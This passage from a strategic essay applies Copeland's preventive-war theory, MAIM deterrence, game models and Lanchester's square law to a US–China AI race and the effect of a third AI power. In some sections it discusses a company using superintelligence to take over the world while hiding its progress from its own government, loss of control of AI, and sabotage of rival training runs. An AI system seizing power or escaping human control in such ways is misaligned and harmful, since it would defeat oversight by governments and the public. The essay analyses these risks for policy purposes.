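Officials may find the next such claim harder to dismiss. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether the claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage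 gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. The participants made no real decisions, but their discussions show how a company's unverified announcement could enter the calculation at the centre of Copeland's theory.

Secrecy can have a similar effect. Beijing has known since December that American companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but not which algorithms are affected or how long Washington has known. A cautious Chinese planner might assume that American agencies can read some Chinese messages. The announcement could therefore have changed Beijing's estimate of the balance even if the United States gained nothing from the discovery.

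A government may also misjudge its own position. The majority in the September ruling took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. If the Pentagon doubted its suppliers, it would discount its own lead. A Chinese analyst would still count every American data centre, so both could think their own country was falling behind.

### When a company would count as a pole

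The verdict would change if one company held a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers think a non-state actor that reached superintelligence first could take over the world, and Segal imagines laboratories using superintelligence to launch cyberattacks or build new weapons. The company would have to hide its progress from its own government until it was too strong to stop, because officials could otherwise arrest its executives or occupy its data centres. Its AI would have to take the place of an army, for instance by disabling other countries' weapons. The company would also need a long lead over its competitors, which might be hard to get, since in cryptography, at least, two companies made their discoveries separately.

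Such a company would not restrain an attacker as Copeland expects a third great power to. With a decisive advantage, it would be the only pole. Governments that expected this would have a reason to seize the company or, if it was abroad, to attack the country that hosted it. If its leaders used the advantage to take over the American government, the United States would have new rulers, but the number of poles would stay the same.

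A company could become an ordinary pole only by acquiring what states have, including secure territory and weapons that a great power feared. The English East India Company got partway there. It ruled much of India and kept a very large army, but it answered to the British government, which took over its territories and troops in 1858. An early sign that an AI company had gone further would be a wartime refusal that its government could neither overrule nor work around. Anthropic's refusal does not meet that test, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

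## Whether falling behind in AI could lead a nuclear power to attack

If neither the middle powers nor the companies are poles, the AI race has two poles, unless Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it a third. With only two, the lower of Copeland's thresholds for major war applies. But each of the two could devastate the other with nuclear weapons, however good its own AI is.

### Which country would be declining

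Judged by compute, China is falling behind. American companies have several times as much, and the gap will grow if they can use it to speed up their own research. Beijing could probably tolerate that if it only meant a smaller share of the market. It would have much more to fear if American AI could find China's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. China could then no longer retaliate, and its survival would depend on what Washington chose to do. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry about both capabilities. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", the United States uses its advantage to end another country's independent existence.

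Beijing may also treat an American company's lead as a lead for the American government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. These writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon would do little to reassure a planner in Beijing who thinks this way.

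The United States could also be the declining state, because it could lose its lead in AI. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing overtakes the American laboratories and comes close to building a self-improving superintelligence. Washington might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control the system.

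Copeland considers a state most dangerous when it is ahead in military power but behind in economic and potential power. The United States partly fits this description. By Lind's figures, it spends more than China on its armed forces but has a smaller economy. It is not behind in AI, however, because it still has far more chips. If China closed that gap, the United States would fit Copeland's description much more closely.

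In a world of several great powers, Copeland would expect an attack only from a state with marked military superiority, which would rule China out. In a world of two, he would expect that a state roughly equal to its rival could also attack, so either China or the United States might do so. China probably has the stronger motive. It has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, so a technical breakthrough would threaten its deterrent sooner. The United States has better means of attack but could wait longer, because it would keep a large nuclear arsenal even if Chinese AI were superior.

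Neither government currently seems to see its own decline as deep and inevitable. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. This is the best evidence against an early war, but it can go out of date quickly. Mazarr wrote before American companies announced that their models had found flaws in widely used encryption.

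### Sabotage, limited strikes and major war

Writers on AI use "attack" for anything from sabotage to all-out war. A government might corrupt a rival's training run through a cyberattack or by bribing an engineer. It might fire missiles at a few data centres and hope the fighting stopped there. Or it might start an all-out war to destroy its rival as a great power. Copeland's thresholds concern only this last kind of attack, so a prediction that governments will sabotage each other's AI does not imply that they will fight an all-out war.

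Sabotage is comparatively cheap, and the attacker can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war over it. A missile strike is much harder to overlook, but India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombarded each other in May 2025 and stopped after four days. Strikes between nuclear powers can therefore stay limited, though India and Pakistan are poor countries that border each other and have long practice in managing such crises, so they may not be a good guide to the United States and China.

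The smaller attacks matter to Copeland's theory because they can lead to a larger one. He expects declining states in the nuclear age to run risks rather than plan major wars, and those risks could include sabotage and limited strikes. A limited fight between the only two great powers would become a major war if both mobilised fully and the survival of one was at stake.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses "preemption" differently, to mean rushing out an unsafe AGI to stop a rival from deploying one first. That may be a more likely response to falling behind than an attack, and it could also be catastrophic.

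### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The *Time* article popularised a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

The argument behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts from the premise that a rival with superintelligence will either control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states lose in both cases, so they will disable the project without waiting to find out which will happen, perhaps starting with covert operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical damage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes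 on the power supply as well as on the computers. Governments that foresee this should give up trying for a monopoly, so MAIM, if it works, prevents both the monopoly and the war.

MAIM, like Copeland's theory, predicts that the state that is falling behind will act first, but under MAIM that state has an alternative to war. If a cyberattack could reliably set back a rival's laboratory by a year, a declining state could stop its decline at far lower risk, and would be less tempted to go to war while the two were still roughly equal.

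Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that each country's AI depends on hundreds of sites, and that neither side could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. An attacker would also have no obvious threshold for deciding when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* similarly objects that the United States and China would have to watch each other's most secret research, and would likely fail. A government with poor information could miss a real breakthrough, or bomb a rival that hadn't made one.

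Timing adds to the risk of an attack. Mazarr points out that a country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may then be able to block an attack. A rival therefore has to strike early, when it has the least evidence that a strike is necessary. Mazarr expects each side to scrutinise the other with near paranoia, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

He also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep it by having both sides be ready to strike first.

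The number of targets could fall, however, if governments took the race more seriously. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a state trying to keep superintelligence secret would probably have to centralise the work, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack.

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that if Beijing believes this too, it has good reason to attack before the United States gets there. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but Katzke and Futerman reply that the race would then have to be dangerously close, with almost all resources going into capability.

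This is a strong objection to a plan that assumes the winner would gain a decisive advantage and its rival would not try to stop it. Rendall and colleagues raise it against the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to win the AI race and then negotiate from strength. But the objection doesn't show that an attack is likely. If superintelligence would not bring a decisive advantage, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack.

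### RAND's conditions for a preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) present a framework in which a government is most likely to go to war over AGI when its leaders expect explosive economic growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops it first.

Each of these beliefs removes a reason to wait. A government can tolerate its rival's growth if it expects that growth to be modest. If it expects explosive growth but no decisive weapon, it can expect to be poorer than its rival but still safe. Slow change would give it time to rearm, and if the rival's lead were temporary, it would have a chance to catch up. Only a leader who holds all four beliefs faces what Copeland calls deep and inevitable decline. The first two make the decline deep, and the last two make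 it hard to escape peacefully.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This fits Copeland better than MAIM, because a state with a monopoly is strong but begins to decline as soon as a rival starts to catch up. It also knows that AGI is real because it has it, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly must risk war over something nobody has yet built. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is an encouraging precedent. The United States let that monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, though some Americans urged it to attack.

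The abstract of another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the term preventive "attacks", while the working paper uses preventive "war". The difference matters because a low probability of war is compatible with a higher probability of sabotage or a single strike.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and his at the other. Much of the distance between them may come from what each assumes that leaders will believe. Patell and Guest identify three things about which an adversary might be uncertain: whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it to trample anyone. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the danger as the adversary sees it:

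P(trampled) = P(possible) × P(obtained, if possible) × P(used, if obtained)

Suppose that Chinese leaders put these at 30%, 50% and 20%. The product is 3%, so a strike on American data centres that halved the danger would reduce it by 1.5 percentage points. Leaders who thought nuclear war exactly as bad as being trampled should order the strike only if it added less than 1.5 points to the risk of nuclear war, and no strike on the American mainland is that safe. With estimates of 90%, 90% and 80%, the product is about 65%, and the same leaders would accept up to 32 points of extra risk. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a rational government could find an attack absurd one year and tempting a few years later, even if the number of poles stayed the same.

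The formula also helps identify possible remedies. Patell and Guest want the United States to lower the third probability by demonstrating restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, address the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive reaching AGI second. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening the infrastructure.

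Resilience can conflict with MAIM, which works only while data centres remain vulnerable. If the United States buried its computers under mountains, China could no longer sabotage them and would have to either accept its decline or do something worse than sabotage. Resilience is therefore safest when both countries have it and the weaker one thinks that it too could withstand the other's lead.

### The CNAS proposal and the replies to it

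The idea of bombing data centres reached a wider public in late August 2026, when CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes divides the coming years into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if it is unclear when AGI arrives.

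The report's recommendations are milder than the headlines that followed. Stokes asks Washington to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants diplomatic channels to Beijing. According to the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang, which draws on the *South China Morning Post*, the interventions he lists are diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. He has in mind a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, that puts China ahead despite the present American lead. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager…* (2026), quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous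 option and the most likely to end in war.

At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such a step. He conceded that for decades American agencies had not been organised to steal technological secrets. This supports the objection about observability, because the government that is supposed to recognise the critical moment does not yet know what to look for.

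In Stokes's scenario, the United States is the declining state, and it attacks to stop China from gaining a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash rank this as the less likely kind of attack.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them. He warned that a strike risked a hot war between two nuclear powers. In Shanghai, the AI researcher Peng Jiahao responded in a Kankan News interview, under a headline claiming that America was getting anxious.

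Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist *Global Times*, went much further. According to the Taiwanese site yam News, he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. Hu said he wanted to deter a war, not start one, and urged China to keep enlarging its nuclear arsenal.

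Hu holds no government office, and Beijing might respond differently. But he identifies the main weakness of any plan for a limited strike, which is that the country under attack decides whether it stays limited. Chinese leaders would not know whether more missiles would follow the first ones. They might suspect that the Americans were blinding them before a larger attack, especially if the same data centres served the Chinese army.

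His call for more warheads is in some ways reassuring, though it could also alarm Washington. A larger and better hidden arsenal would be harder for any American AI to neutralise, which could let China halt the most frightening part of its decline without fighting. Copeland similarly expects states to try arms build-ups before war.

### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

China's strongest motive for war depends on AI making its nuclear forces useless. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it will, in his chapter "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution" in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat a missile shield or a hunt for submarines and launchers, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. AI may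 also help the defender by making nuclear forces harder to find, and spies may soon copy whatever the leader has discovered.

Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That is fair, but if nobody can say what superintelligence would do, leaders can't be confident that it would disarm a nuclear power, and they would have to risk their country on a guess.

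Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that there will be a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme, since cyberattacks might not be enough.

Fear could cause a war even if a state's deterrent is secure. Even if AI could never support a successful first strike, leaders who believed that it might would be quick to launch in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might also hand part of the decision to machines, so that its missiles would be launched even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as the "dead hand". Hidden cyberattacks add another danger. If one government had secretly compromised its rival's forces, both could enter a confrontation confident of their strength, because the rival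 would not know.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as the main reason to worry. In 1962, the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war over missiles that had not been fired and might never have been. President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to run a similar risk over AI if it could plainly see its rival's systems going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

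In an AI crisis, both the threat and its removal would be harder to verify than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The 1962 crisis ended when the Soviet Union shipped its missiles home, under American observation, in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A government could shut down a model, but it would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy, and its researchers would still know the methods. An AI crisis might therefore be less likely to begin, because the evidence would be unclear, but harder to end.

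Such a war might begin over Taiwan rather than AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over the island, which makes many advanced chips, turns into a war. This seems more plausible than a strike on data centres, because each government would only have to be a little less willing to back down in a dispute that both already take seriously, rather than decide that an AI system was worth a nuclear war.

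### Games with two players

Several researchers have modelled the race mathematically, mostly as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other chooses. The table gives an example with invented payoffs, listing the American payoff first.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
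| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains from sabotage, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and China reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by refraining.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating, which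 gives them more reason to cooperate. A possible explanation is that a player who falls behind early in an AI race may be too weak to punish anyone later. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once both countries face growing dangers from misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI to others.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the same structure to the pace of development and find that the incentives favour speeding up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing increases the risk of losing control of the AI, and that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leader from getting far ahead. In their revised matrix, a country that races alone gets 3 units of value, the same as if neither had raced, and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, or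 with each 5 in the table above replaced by a 3, mutual restraint becomes stable as long as each side trusts the other, but a government that doubts its rival still does better to race.

These results follow from payoffs that nobody has measured. The models show which assumptions lead to conflict, but they are not evidence of how likely conflict is.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 sessions of an AI strategy game over four years, with players acting for governments and technology companies. The facilitators noticed that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made relations less stable. This gives reason to doubt that a limited strike would settle the matter. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game for the observation that runners-up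 in a race to superintelligence regularly turn to direct military conflict.

Copeland's theory would predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is what facilitators remember, and "regularly" doesn't specify how often it occurred. The players also knew that nobody would die and had only an afternoon to win, so they may have started wars that a real cabinet would spend months trying to avoid.

RAND's exercise on a Chinese AGI programme has a different limitation, since the participants advised only the American government. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues found would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that belief in a first-mover advantage is important. It also suggests that a government might drop its normal checks when it is most likely to misread its rival.

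Root's model and the prisoner's dilemma each have two players, and RAND's exercise is about two countries. Gruetzemacher's game has more participants, but the companies in it are not poles. To test Copeland's claim about polarity, researchers would have to run the same game with two nuclear-armed rivals and with three, and compare how often the declining power attacked.

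## What a credible third AI power would do to the incentive for preventive war

Copeland gives no figures for how much stronger a declining state must be when it faces several great powers instead of one. A simple model of combat can supply some, purely as an illustration. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described two forces firing at each other, each losing units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still in action. Call the declining state's strength D and its rival's R. If their units are equally good, then at every moment

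dD/dt = −R and dR/dt = −D

It follows that D² and R² both fall at the same rate, 2DR, so the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle. When the rival has nothing left, the winner has

survivors = √(D² − R²)

Under Lanchester's square law, a state with a strength of 125 that destroys a rival with a strength of 100 has 75 left, because 125² − 100² = 75².

If there are only two great powers, the winner can be content with 75, since nobody is left to take advantage of its losses. But suppose that a third power, T, has a strength of 80 and stays out. The winner would then be weaker than a country that hadn't fought at all. To end the war no weaker than T, the declining state must start with at least

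D = √(R² + T²)

which is about 128. If T joined R at once, D would have to outmatch the two combined, which takes 180. If T hesitated and joined only after R had lost half its strength, D would need about 156.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of T, with R always at 100.

| Strength of T | D needed if T stays out | D needed if T joins when R is half beaten | D needed if T joins at once |
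|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 102 | 111 | 120 |
| 40 | 108 | 125 | 140 |
| 80 | 128 | 156 | 180 |
| 100 | 141 | 173 | 200 |

The threshold rises gradually as T gets stronger, without a jump when a two-power world becomes a three-power one. Whether a system counts as bipolar or multipolar therefore depends partly on T's strength. A declining state with a strength of 125 could attack if T had a strength of 40 and was sure to stay out, but not if T had 80.

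Small countries matter much more as allies than as bystanders. A bystander with a fifth of R's strength raises the threshold by only 2%, but the same country raises it by 20% if it fights from the start. T can discourage war as a bystander without doing anything, but it has to be large to have much effect.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model assumes that units on all sides are equally effective, that the war continues until one side has nothing left, and that nobody brings in reinforcements or uses nuclear weapons. Changing these assumptions can change the results substantially. If T built up its forces from 80 to 100 while the others fought, D would need 141 instead of 128. A surprise attack that destroyed 30 of R's 100 before R could respond would reduce the number D needs from 128 to 106.

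The square law also assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy at once. If geography forced the two armies to fight unit against unit, they would lose strength one for one and the winner would keep D − R. Even a passive T with a strength of 80 would then raise the threshold to 180.

A declining state might also accept a worse result than the model requires. If its leaders expected to sink to 60 without a war, they might accept a war that left them with 60, even though T would still have 80. The state would then need a starting strength of about 117.

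Strength is a single number here, and nobody knows how much a frontier model would add to it, so the overall pattern in the table is more useful than any particular figure.

### Rescuing the victim or helping to destroy it

T could also join the attacker. Theorists disagree about how likely that is, and so about whether three great powers are unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

The optimistic argument begins with three powers of about equal strength. If one absorbed another, it would be twice as strong as the third, which would have no way to catch up and no ally left. The third power therefore has to rescue the victim, even one it dislikes, and a potential attacker that expects this will keep the peace. Motin traces this argument to Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*. He also cites Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, who think a weakening power is safer in a system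 of three than in a system of two, where nobody can correct an imbalance.

Wagner models international politics as a game in which no authority enforces agreements, and finds that systems of two to five states can be stable and that three is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable number. This does not mean that three powers are inherently peaceful, because states can survive in a stable system and still fight wars. Wagner finds that some distributions of power also bring peace, and that the more stable of these are unequal. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, distinguish system stability, in which no state is eliminated, from resource stability, in which no state loses resources either. They conclude only that both are possible.

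The pessimists, including Randall Schweller and Motin, point out that two powers can destroy the third. Under Lanchester's law, they could do so with few losses. If two states with 100 units of force each attack a third with 100, they keep 173 of their combined 200, whereas a war between two equals would leave both with nothing. An isolated state can look for another partner in a system of five great powers, but in a system of three there is none.

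Motin also argues that three powers have three relationships that could break down, while two powers have only one. This is a reason to think that three powers are more dangerous than two, but not that they are more dangerous than five, because five powers have ten such relationships. His claim that three is the worst number therefore has to rest on the shortage of partners.

Formal work on bargaining gives the pessimists some support. Gallop (2016) models a dispute among three states that have complete information and can keep their promises. Under those conditions, two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, but Gallop shows that adding a third can make war unavoidable. To illustrate one way this could happen, with an example that is not Gallop's, suppose three states are dividing something worth 100, and any two could seize all of it from the third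 while losing 10 in the fighting. However they divide it, some pair will hold at most 67 together and could get 90 by attacking.

For this to lead to war, the two attackers must trust each other to share what they take, and Wagner doubts that they can. If one attacker is seizing the victim's resources unopposed while the other is tied down by fighting, the second may do better to side with the victim than to let the first grow stronger. A victim can keep its independence because its enemies cannot stop each other from taking too much. Wagner suggests that the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

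Wagner also finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements can make the system less stable, contrary to most writing on cooperation. Attackers who could bind each other would have less reason to change sides. If the United States and China learned to verify each other's promises about AI, they could restrain their own race, but they could also enforce a pact against a newcomer. They wouldn't need force if they could agree not to sell it chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a rough precedent, in which the two superpowers cooperated during the Cold War to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

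AI could also affect whether a state can change sides in time. In Wagner's game, how much a victim keeps depends on how fast an attacker can absorb its resources compared with how fast other states can redirect their forces. If an attacker could copy a country's models or disable its data centres in a few hours, the attacker's partner might have no time to reconsider.

### Schweller's 9-6-3 example

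Most systems of three powers are unequal. Motin retells an example of Schweller's in which the strongest power, A, has nine points, B has six and C has three. Any two can combine to defeat the other and divide its points roughly in proportion to their own strength.

| Alliance | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
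| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

B and C each do best by joining the other. If C helps A, it gains two points but is left alone with a power more than twice its size. If it helps B instead, it gains three points and ends up half as strong as the other survivor. This is why Motin expects the two weaker powers to combine.

The example leaves out the cost of fighting. B and C together have nine points, the same as A, so under Lanchester's law a war between their alliance and A would destroy all three. The alliance that suits the weaker powers best can therefore stop A from attacking, but it has little prospect of conquering A.

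This brings the example closer to the optimists' view than it first appears. Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that a threatened state could sometimes save itself by giving one of its attackers enough resources to hold exactly half of the system's total. A state with exactly half is evenly matched against the others combined. In the 9-6-3 example, A already has half, so if B and C stand together, nobody has much to gain by starting a war.

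The United States, China and a smaller third AI power might be in similar proportions, although China currently has far less than two thirds of American compute. The example implies that the third power should lean towards China. But Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are American allies, and none shows any sign that the American lead in chips is pushing it towards China. Motin's prediction fits Russia much better. He thinks Russia would gain in Europe and the Middle East if American power receded.

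Evidence from a wider range of conflicts also counts against the prediction. Ruggiero, a political scientist at Princeton, used data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate what makes countries join a fight, and found that they tend to bandwagon, or side with the stronger party. Many of these countries were not great powers and had less to fear from a victorious ally than C does, so the finding weakens Schweller's argument more for middle powers than for poles.

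A third power's effect on the incentive to attack also depends on distance. *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) adds geography to a model of three countries and shows that in a stable system only certain countries can act as the balancer. It cites Britain in the 18th and 19th centuries as an example. A Franco-British AI power could carry out cyber operations anywhere, but it could send only a small part of its forces to the western Pacific. If it had a strength of 40 at home but only 20 in the Pacific, China would need 120 to attack the United States there, not 140.

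### How alignment changes the effect

Suppose a third AI power with a strength of 40 has met all four conditions, and one of the two leaders is declining while the other has a strength of 100. The table shows how strong the declining leader would have to be to attack, depending on the third power's alignment. The last row is for a country that has the same AI industry but can't defend it, and so isn't a credible third power.

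| Third power | Threshold for a declining China | Threshold for a declining United States |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 108 to 140 | 108 to 140 |
| Allied to the United States for defence only | 140 | 108 |
| Allied to the United States in any war | 140 | 60 |
| Allied to China for defence only | 108 | 140 |
| Supplier to both, and certain to stay out | 108 | 108 |
| Too weak to defend itself | 100 | 100 |

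An independent power restrains both leaders because neither can be sure what it will do. A cautious government would plan for the higher figure, but one that was desperate or too ready to believe its own diplomats might plan for 108.

A third power allied with the United States would restrain China more than it would restrain the United States. Most alliances oblige members to help only if one of them is attacked, so the ally could stay out of a war that Washington started. It might still gain on a United States exhausted by the war, but Washington would worry about that less than if the third power were not an ally. The dangerous case is an ally that would follow the United States into any war. The United States could then attack with a strength of only 60, because its ally would supply the other 40.

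A strong American ally would also make China's decline look steeper, giving Beijing more reason to consider an attack even as the ally made that attack less likely to succeed. The lower chance of success probably matters more for deliberate war, since a failed attack would not stop the decline. In a crisis, the stronger motive could matter more.

A third AI power allied with China would have the opposite effects. It would make an American attack harder and Chinese leaders less anxious about falling behind, but it would also bring the two camps closer to parity, which Washington might see as the start of its own decline. No obvious candidate exists. Russia leans towards China but has no frontier AI. If it relied on Chinese models, it would be Beijing's customer, and its nuclear arsenal would not make it an AI power.

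AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which middle powers would find it especially hard to choose a side. The United States keeps its best models for trusted partners, while China, unable to catch up quickly, sells its own cheaply or gives them away. Middle powers must then choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheaper Chinese models that would align them with China. A country that chose China could regret it if the restricted American models proved important to its security. To get the American models, a country would have to secure its data centres, enforce export controls and protect model weights from theft. Each step would tie it more closely to the American camp, so it could gain frontier capability but lose much of its independence.

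A country that supplies both leaders has good commercial reasons to stay out of a war between them. Ruggiero's estimates suggest that this can make war more likely. Economic ties make other countries less likely to join a war, which keeps wars smaller, but attackers who expect fewer opponents attack more often. A supplier could still help prevent war before a crisis begins, if the declining leader trusted it to keep selling chips or models.

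A country that has valuable data centres but cannot defend them leaves the threshold at 100, however good its AI is. It may also give the two leading powers something to fight over. Motin argues that when one of three powers collapses, the other two will race to seize its resources, because neither can let the other have them all. The same reasoning applies to a valuable but undefended AI industry. If China moved to capture one, the United States might destroy the data centres to keep China from using them, and the two could end up at war over a country that was trying to stay neutral.

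### The years before a third power arrives

A new AI power would take years to build its data centres and longer to fit its models into its armed forces, so both leading powers would see it coming. The risk described here is an inference from Copeland's theory. Copeland does not discuss it, and nobody has tested it for AI.

Suppose the declining state has a strength of 120, its rival has 100 and the newcomer has 20. While the newcomer stays out, the threshold is 102, so an attack is possible. In five years, the newcomer will have 80 and the threshold will be 128, while the declining state may be down to 110. Its leaders know they will soon lose the option of war, which could tempt them to attack now. A policy that would make war less likely in 2035 could therefore make it more likely in 2030.

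But the declining state might also welcome the newcomer. It fears what its rival will do after overtaking it, and a third power would restrain the rival too. If China were falling behind the United States, for instance, an independent European AI power might reassure Beijing, because Washington would have to consider how Europe would respond before using its advantage against China. In Patell and Guest's terms, Europe would lower the probability that the United States would trample anyone, so China would have less to fear from waiting.

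A declining state should therefore be most tempted to act early if it expects the newcomer to side with its rival. A Franco-British programme that looked like an extension of the American one would alarm Beijing more than one that Washington had tried to stop.

An alarmed government might also attack the newcomer, which would be a much easier target than its main rival. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Five years later Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites, and the Nixon administration discouraged them. Governments have thus proposed combining with a rival against a rising third power, but both attempts failed because neither superpower wanted to help the other gain, much as Wagner's argument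 would lead us to expect.

Whether a country acquires a deterrent before or after it builds frontier AI affects the risk of preventive attack. France and Britain already have nuclear weapons, so attacking a joint AI programme of theirs would be extremely risky from the start. If Japan or Saudi Arabia built frontier-scale data centres first and then sought a deterrent, it would be vulnerable to attack until it had one, and its efforts to get one would alarm its neighbours.

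Governments can also compensate a state that expects to lose from a coming shift in power. When Germany reunified in 1990, Moscow had good reason to fear a larger Germany in NATO. Bonn offered Moscow money and agreed to limit the size of the German army, and the treaty barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. A new AI power might similarly accept limits on military use or promise to sell models to both leaders. This would work only if the declining state expected the newcomer to keep its word once it became strong.

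### If the winner gains more than the war costs

A third power that stays out of a war restrains the other two only if fighting would weaken the winner. AI could remove this restraint if victory brought a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that follows is also an inference, because Copeland's theory concerns wars in which armies and economies wear each other down.

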